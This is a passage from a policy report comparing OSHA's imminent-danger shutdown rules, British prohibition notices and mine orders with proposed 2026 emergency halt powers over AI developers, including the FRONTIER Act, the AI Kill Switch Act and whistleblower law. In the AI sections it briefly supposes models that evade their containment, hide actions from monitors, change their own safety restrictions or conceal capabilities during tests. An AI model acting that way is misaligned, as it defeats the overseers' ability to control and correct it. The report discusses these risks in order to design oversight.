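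A British inspector can stop work even when the danger is not imminent, so they could stop the crane with the fraying cable even if everybody agreed that the cable would hold for another month. An OSHA lawyer would have to persuade a judge that the cable might snap before the ordinary citation process could deal with it.

An employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, an independent body that mostly hears disputes between workers and employers. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. British employers therefore get a more independent hearing than California employers, but they have no legal right to one within 24 hours.

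British inspectors use the power often. In the late 2010s the Health and Safety Executive, the main national safety regulator, carried out around 20,000 planned inspections a year and served well over a thousand prohibition notices. Some of the notices followed accidents or complaints instead, but the rate per inspection was still several times higher than California's in 1987. Britain's lower threshold probably explains much of the difference. If Congress wanted OSHA to use a shutdown power rarely, the wording of the threshold would matter at least as much as who signs the order.

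In 2013 an inspector decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck of an offshore oil installation unsafe, and served a notice on the operator, Chevron. Chevron appealed and had the metal tested. The tests showed it was strong enough, and the tribunal cancelled the notice. The inspector argued that the tribunal should have considered only what an inspector could have known at the time, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018) that a tribunal can use later evidence to decide whether the danger was real.

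The inspector in that case was wrong about the metal but did not abuse the power. Visible corrosion on a stairway high above the sea is a good reason to keep people off it until someone tests it. Some such mistakes are unavoidable if inspectors have to act before they are certain.

### Whether the fear of abuse came true

The low rates in California and the mines are good evidence against the most extreme fear of 1970, that inspectors would close businesses casually. Dent told the House that people had once predicted the coal law would close every mine in the country. Nearly twenty years later, about 99 percent of mine inspections ended without an imminent danger order.

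But the rates do not show whether the orders inspectors issued were justified. Most inspections find nothing that is about to kill someone, so orders would be rare even if inspectors were often mistaken. If half of California's 72 orders had been unjustified, the rate would still have been 0.4 percent, and 36 employers would have had a serious grievance.

Low rates of shutdown orders are even weaker evidence against the fear that unions would press inspectors to close plants during pay disputes. A single such order could do great damage but would hardly change an annual total. GAO did not try to check whether inspectors issued more orders at workplaces with labor disputes and whether the hazards were real, which would be necessary to find out if this happened.

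An inspector could also misuse the power without issuing an order. Threatening to close a machine may get an employer to fix a deadly hazard immediately, which is the main argument for the power, but an inspector could use the same threat to get an employer to accept a doubtful citation. A count of orders would not include either case.

The share of orders that employers overturn on appeal would be better evidence, but it is hard to find. MSHA's public list leaves out orders that were later vacated (cancelled), so outsiders can't use it to work out what proportion failed. Publishing the missing orders would be an easy way to let them check how often mine inspectors get it wrong.

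Even that proportion would depend on how strictly the reviewers judged the inspectors. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), a federal appeals court upheld a mine inspector's order and said reviewers should support an inspector's finding unless there was evidence that the inspector had abused their discretion. An honest mistake like the one about Chevron's stairway might well survive that test, though it would not survive the British one. A regulator could therefore have few overturned orders because its inspectors are careful or because its reviewers are lenient.

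Mine operators have a reason to contest orders they think are wrong. When an order stops work, federal law requires the operator to pay the idled miners for the rest of the shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if a judge later cancels the order. The operator therefore pays wages as well as losing production when an order is mistaken. The requirement also means that miners do not lose money when an inspector protects them, although someone suspicious of unions might worry that it rewards false alarms.

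The evidence is incomplete, but opponents of shutdown powers predicted serious harm and have had more than fifty years to collect examples from mines and from Britain. GAO looked for evidence of such harm and found little. Inspectors have certainly issued some bad orders that harmed employers. But abuse was probably uncommon, because mining companies and California employers have lawyers and lobbyists who would have publicized it.

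The California and mining examples are better evidence for a limited power to stop work than for a broad one. California's orders cover only the area of the hazard, and employers can demand a hearing within a day. Mine inspectors know one industry well. Opponents said the Daniels bill would allow an entire business to be closed for five days, and a power that broad might have caused more trouble.

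### Federal bills since 1991

The most serious attempt to change section 13 began in 1991, when Democrats introduced bills in both chambers to broadly reform the OSH Act. The House bill, H.R. 3160, relied on large fines for employers who refused to act. GAO pointed out that the bill would not have given OSHA the authority to stop work without a court order, which mine inspectors and some states had.

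Some supporters seem to have thought the reform went further. *Hearing Report* (Clason, 1991), an OSHA memo on a Senate hearing that October, lists the parts of the Senate version that each witness supported. According to the memo, Eula Bingham, who had run OSHA under President Jimmy Carter, praised the bill for strengthening enforcement, "including shut down authority in imminent danger situations". Philip Landrigan, a former official at the government's workplace health research institute, also supported that authority. Morton Corn, who had run OSHA under President Gerald Ford, supported "improved authority", which is closer to what GAO found in the House bill. The memo's summary of the testimony may be imprecise, or the witnesses may have regarded large fines as a kind of shutdown power.

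Two former heads of OSHA, one from a Republican administration and one from a Democratic one, supported the idea. This suggests that it was not especially partisan among people who had run the agency, though neither of them had to get it through Congress.

Congress did not pass the reform by the end of 1992, so Democrats tried again in 1993. The U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Occupational Safety and Health Reform Act* (1993), S. 575, contained nearly the same imminent danger clause as H.R. 1280, the House bill described earlier. Both bills provided for a warning tag and daily fines but left shutdowns to the courts.

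The two bills differed on what a worker could refuse. S. 575 protected workers who refused any duty that "would expose" them to the tagged danger. The House version, H.R. 1280, protected workers who refused a duty that the notice identified as the source of the danger. If OSHA tagged the crane with the fraying cable, a worker could clearly refuse to sweep the floor beneath it under S. 575. Under H.R. 1280, the employer could argue that the notice concerned the crane and did not mention sweeping.

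The bills also differed on less urgent hazards. H.R. 1280 would generally have made employers start correcting every serious violation even while they contested the citation. S. 575 would have required this only if OSHA stated in the citation that the risk was too substantial to wait. An employer who objected would have got a faster decision from the Review Commission. The Senate bill gave employers more protection but depended on OSHA recognizing the urgent cases at the start.

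Both bills would also have written a right to refuse dangerous work into the Act, on easier terms than those of the refusal rule. Workers would not have had to show there was too little time to call OSHA. They could have refused because of a danger to other employees, which might have covered the engineer who will not approve a faulty pressure vessel. They would have had 180 days to complain about retaliation instead of 30, and the Secretary could have ordered the employer to take them back while the case continued.

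These clauses were a small part of long bills. The bills would also have required safety committees with worker members at most workplaces with more than ten employees, set deadlines for new standards, and extended the Act to state and local government workers. They would have raised the maximum prison term for a willful violation that killed a worker from six months to ten years.

Business groups concentrated on those parts. At the 1991 hearing, a construction industry group objected to the committees, the criminal penalties and the changes to how OSHA sets standards. George Salem, the Labor Department's chief lawyer under President Ronald Reagan, spoke for a business coalition and described the bill as a way for unions to get other things they had long wanted. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, the senior Republican on the committee, wanted the government to carry out the existing law properly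 before changing it. None of the objections that Clason's memo records concerned imminent dangers.

The clause therefore seems to have failed because of the rest of the bill. Neither chamber passed the reform, and it had no realistic chance after Republicans won control of both in November 1994. A bill limited to imminent dangers might have met less resistance, but unions would have had much less reason to fight for it.

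Since 2004 Democrats have repeatedly introduced a smaller reform, the Protecting America's Workers Act. It has mainly aimed to raise penalties, strengthen protection against retaliation and speed up the correction of serious hazards while employers contest citations. It has not become law, and it does not seem to have included a shutdown power. Some Republicans want to reduce OSHA's power instead, and in 2025 Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona reintroduced a bill to abolish the agency.

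Shutdown powers have been easier to get at the state level than at the federal level. A state can run its own workplace safety plan and write the power into its own law, with the federal government paying up to half the cost of the program. The state still has to fund the rest and hire enough inspectors to reach short jobs, such as trench work, before they are finished.

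## What the OSHA example implies for emergency orders against AI developers

In 2026 Congress considered whether an official should be able to halt dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) development without a court order, a question it had settled for workplaces in 1970. Suppose a company's tests suggest that an AI model it is training could help someone make a deadly virus, or has started to get around the controls that contain it. Congress could let an official order the company to stop immediately, or it could require the official to persuade a judge first, as the Secretary of Labor must.

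People who write about AI halt orders do not seem to have discussed section 13. They usually compare AI regulators with agencies that approve products before sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares one company's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that senior officials considered a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's. Section 13 is a closer match for an emergency order because it addresses a danger that has already appeared, but this comparison is this report's inference.

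### Who could order a halt

California nearly adopted a similar court-order requirement for AI in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The state could not have ordered a shutdown itself, and its attorney general would have had to sue for an injunction, even over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's comparison of AI laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*.

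The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the opposite approach in a model bill it wrote for Congress the same year, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created a federal agency to license advanced AI and let officials halt dangerous systems in an emergency without going to court first.

The European Commission can also act without a judge, though not necessarily quickly. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 mainly covers what companies sell, so it is poorly suited to a model that exists only inside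 the company training it.

American AI developers disagree about how much power the government should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a plan from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would not let an outside evaluator block a model's release. Eight days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a framework that would let the government block a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

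Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation that would slow the most advanced development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, writes that the government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This suggests that an agency would decide first and a court might review the decision later. Parekh thinks the proposal comes close to a license to train, because the agency could act even when no danger was imminent.

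Members of the House introduced two more detailed bills on July 23, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Either bill would let an official order a halt without a judge's approval.

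| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must come first | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Running the model and giving users access; training is not listed |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
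| First appeal | To the Secretary, who has 30 days to decide | To the Secretary, who has 5 days to decide |
| Court review | Generally only after a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| Maximum civil fine | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

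An "imminent" catastrophic risk is then one that is "present or impending". Section 13 of the OSH Act requires that the harm be likely to happen soon, while the FRONTIER Act seems to require only that the risk exist now. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could therefore pose a present risk. This threshold is closer to the one for a British prohibition notice than to section 13's. A developer could fairly repeat Eshleman's 1970 complaint that the bill sets no objective standard.

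The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem, because the Secretary must wait for an incident. Some covered incidents are disasters, such as an AI's unintended conduct killing ten people. Others are only warning signs, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitoring system or changing its safety restrictions without permission. The Secretary could act on these warning signs before anyone was hurt, but not on a test result showing that a model could help make a virus.

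Both bills are stronger than the clause Daniels proposed in 1970, which Hathaway thought an employer could ignore. Someone who willfully violates a FRONTIER Act order could go to prison for up to ten years. If the attorney general asks a court to enforce the order and shows a violation, the judge would have to grant an injunction without the usual showing of irreparable harm. That requirement would be the kind of clear instruction from Congress that the Supreme Court looked for, and did not find, in the *Starbucks* case.

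Neither bill is close to becoming law. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but they may face resistance from the White House.

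### The June 2026 export controls

The government has already used a law written for another purpose to force a company to withdraw AI models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, and was the first time the government had extended export controls to AI models in this way.

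The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In practice, as Bullock explains, the company had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely. It also disabled Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

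*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials worried military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. In late June the department let Anthropic give selected partners access. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

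The order was too broad as a safety measure, because Americans lost access over a rule about foreigners. It was also too narrow. Anthropic's American engineers could apparently keep using and developing the models, so the order would have helped little if the danger had been a model escaping its controls. A company also has few ways to challenge such an order, because the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

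Bullock argues that officials had to improvise because Congress had given them no better powers, though he takes no position on whether the order was wise. He says they relied on authorities "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and gave the company no due process. This explanation is plausible for one episode, but it would be more convincing if agencies without a shutdown power usually found a substitute, and OSHA mostly has not.

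OSHA did stretch one of its powers during the pandemic, when it issued the vaccination-or-testing standard that the Supreme Court halted. That case and the June order suggest that officials improvise when they face a national emergency and already have a broad power that might cover it. Both conditions could easily hold for an advanced AI model, though neither does for a trench in Ohio.

A purpose-built power would not necessarily stop this, because officials could still prefer an older law with fewer restrictions. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent that by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other order issued on that ground. But the rule depends on the official's reasons, so if Commerce described its concern as foreign espionage instead of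 catastrophe, it might be able to send another letter like the one in June.

### The case for requiring a judge

The strongest argument in 1970 for requiring a court order was that an official might shut down a workplace for the wrong reasons. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made that argument more persuasive. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security.

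Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

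The California ruling shows that the fear of misuse is more than theoretical. A halt order would hurt an AI company far more than losing military business, so it would be a powerful way to punish a critic or help a competitor. In 1970, members of Congress worried that unions would press inspectors to close a plant during a strike. A cabinet secretary is easier to pressure than an inspector, and AI developers are few, rich and politically prominent. So the low rates at which mine and state inspectors have used their shutdown powers are weak evidence of how a secretary would behave.

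The appeals court's ruling suggests that court review may offer limited protection, because judges often defer to the government on national security. A judge asked to approve a secret emergency order after hearing only from the government's lawyers might defer even more. Still, officials would have to give their reasons in a signed, sworn statement, which is harder to do when the real motive is revenge.

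Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might wait weeks before a court could review an order against it. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing any technical assessment. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct. No court could review the order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary instead let the provisional order expire after 45 days, it seems no court could ever review it. Workers suing under section 13(d) faced a similar problem, since OSHA could end their lawsuit by closing its own case.

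The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that the power is valid but the Secretary used it to punish a company's speech, which is roughly what Anthropic successfully argued in California. Courts are reluctant to read laws as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but a developer could lose weeks arguing about whether the court can.

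These 45 days are nine times as long as the closure that opponents of the Daniels bill found intolerable. The committee version of the Senate's 1970 compromise would have allowed only 72 hours.

The need for speed is also a weaker argument against requiring a judge's approval than it first appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. It is hard to see why the bill's sponsors would accept that delay but object to giving a judge a few hours to review an emergency order.

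An AI regulator could also prepare for court much better than OSHA can. OSHA's lawyers may never have heard of a contractor until the morning they need an order against it. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the government could draft most of a petition in advance and arrange for a judge with the right security clearance to be on call. This would remove much of the delay in the trench example.

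### Where an AI system differs from a trench

An OSHA inspector can see the cracks in a trench from the sidewalk, but the evidence that an AI model is dangerous is usually in test results and computer logs, and experts may disagree about what it means. A model might give alarming answers in a test but be harmless in use, or pass every test while hiding what it can do. This is a reason to be wary of letting a single official act on a first impression. Regular access could help, though. Coal inspectors earned more trust partly because they visited the same mines repeatedly, and evaluators working inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, could come to know those companies just as well.

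The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. An employer often knows more than OSHA about a refinery, but an inspector can walk around it and question the workers. Without the developer's help, a regulator may not know that a model exists. That makes it hard to write the sworn statement that a judge needs before granting an order without notice. It also makes such an order riskier, because the judge has not heard from the people who could correct a mistake. An official who acts on a preliminary determination faces the same problem, so the lack of evidence is mainly an argument for better access and reporting, and does little to settle whether a judge or an official should sign the order.

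Few judges could decide without help whether a model is likely to evade its developer's control. They would face a dispute like the one between the two engineers over the fraying cable, but with much less agreement on the underlying science. In 1970 the alternative to the judge was an inspector, who knew something about workplace hazards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the alternative is the Secretary of Commerce, who may know no more about AI than the judge does. The Secretary must consult the department's top AI security official but can ignore the advice. The expertise argument for bypassing a judge would be stronger if that official made the decision.

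How fast the harm arrives matters more than any of this. A model attacking computer networks could do its damage within minutes, before a judge or a cabinet secretary could act. Only the developer, or whoever runs the computers, could stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. At the other extreme, a training run can last for weeks, which leaves time for a hearing. The choice between an official and a judge matters most for dangers that develop over hours or a day or two, such as a newly discovered way to make a released model help with a weapon. Nobody knows how common those dangers will be, or how many workers have been hurt while OSHA waited for a court.

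The analogy is weakest on who is in danger. Workers in a trench can see the walls and climb out, so the right to refuse gives them some protection while the lawyers prepare a petition. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt have never been near the company and would not know to protect themselves, and there could be thousands of them. Congress gave mine inspectors a shutdown power partly because a single explosion could kill dozens of miners. The same reasoning supports a faster power over AI, and it is the best argument against copying section 13 without changes.

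A mistaken halt could also do more damage when it stops an AI company. The pipe contractor loses a day, while a company whose main model goes offline may lose customers around the world. Some of those customers could be hospitals or power companies, so a sudden shutdown might endanger people. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules, and to consider whether a company could switch to a backup or an older model. The exceptions for furnaces and chemical plants in section 13 of the OSH Act serve the same purpose.

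Halting a training run is usually much less disruptive than letting a glass furnace go cold, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can normally resume from the last one. The company still pays for idle computers and may fall behind its rivals. These losses could be large over 45 days but much smaller over three.

These differences favor letting an official act first, but for a much shorter time than the FRONTIER Act allows. An order of about three days would give the government time to prepare a case and the developer time to answer it, and a judge could then decide whether to extend it. This is close to what the Senate proposed in 1970. The order could be easier to issue against training than against a model the public already depends on. An official could still abuse this power, because a three-day closure at the wrong moment can punish a company, but the official would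 know that a judge would examine the reasons within the week.

### When AI employees refuse or report dangerous work

The engineers who build and test a model are the people most likely to notice early that it is dangerous. OSHA's refusal rule would barely protect them, because it covers only dangers to the worker who refuses. An engineer who refuses to continue a training run is usually in no physical danger and is worried about the public.

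Section 11(c) protects complaints about safety at work, so it has the same limitation when the engineer complains instead of refusing. A group of engineers who walked out together might try to rely on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects group action over working conditions, but the company could reply that a threat to the public is not a working condition. The Act would not protect senior engineers who supervise others.

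Other laws protect AI employees who report a danger, but not usually those who refuse to work on it. LawAI, the legal research group that published Bullock's article, has pointed out that California's existing whistleblower law covers reports that a company is breaking the law. Training a dangerous model may be legal, so an employee who reports the danger may not be protected. LawAI wants protection for anyone who discloses a risk to public safety, whether or not the company has broken a law or its own policies.

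California partly filled the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of advanced AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A programmer without those duties who finds the same evidence may have to rely on the older law. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS.

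No general federal law protects AI whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, which might include an executive's false statements about safety. Complaints under the act go to OSHA. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Bullock calls this bill the gold standard. He criticized the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, for protecting only people who report violations of federal law.

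Even under Grassley's approach, the engineer would have to choose between continuing the work and risking the job. A better model for refusals might be the law that protects railroad workers who refuse to approve the use of dangerous track. Congress could similarly protect an AI safety tester who refuses to approve a model's release. The company could still overrule the tester, but the refusal would leave a record for a regulator or a judge.

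An emergency order could also make it safer for employees to refuse dangerous work. California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a company to stop a training run, an engineer in California who refused to restart it would probably be protected, much as the warning tag in the 1993 reform bills would have protected a pipe layer. Before the order, the engineer could report the danger but would have no clear right to stop working on the run.
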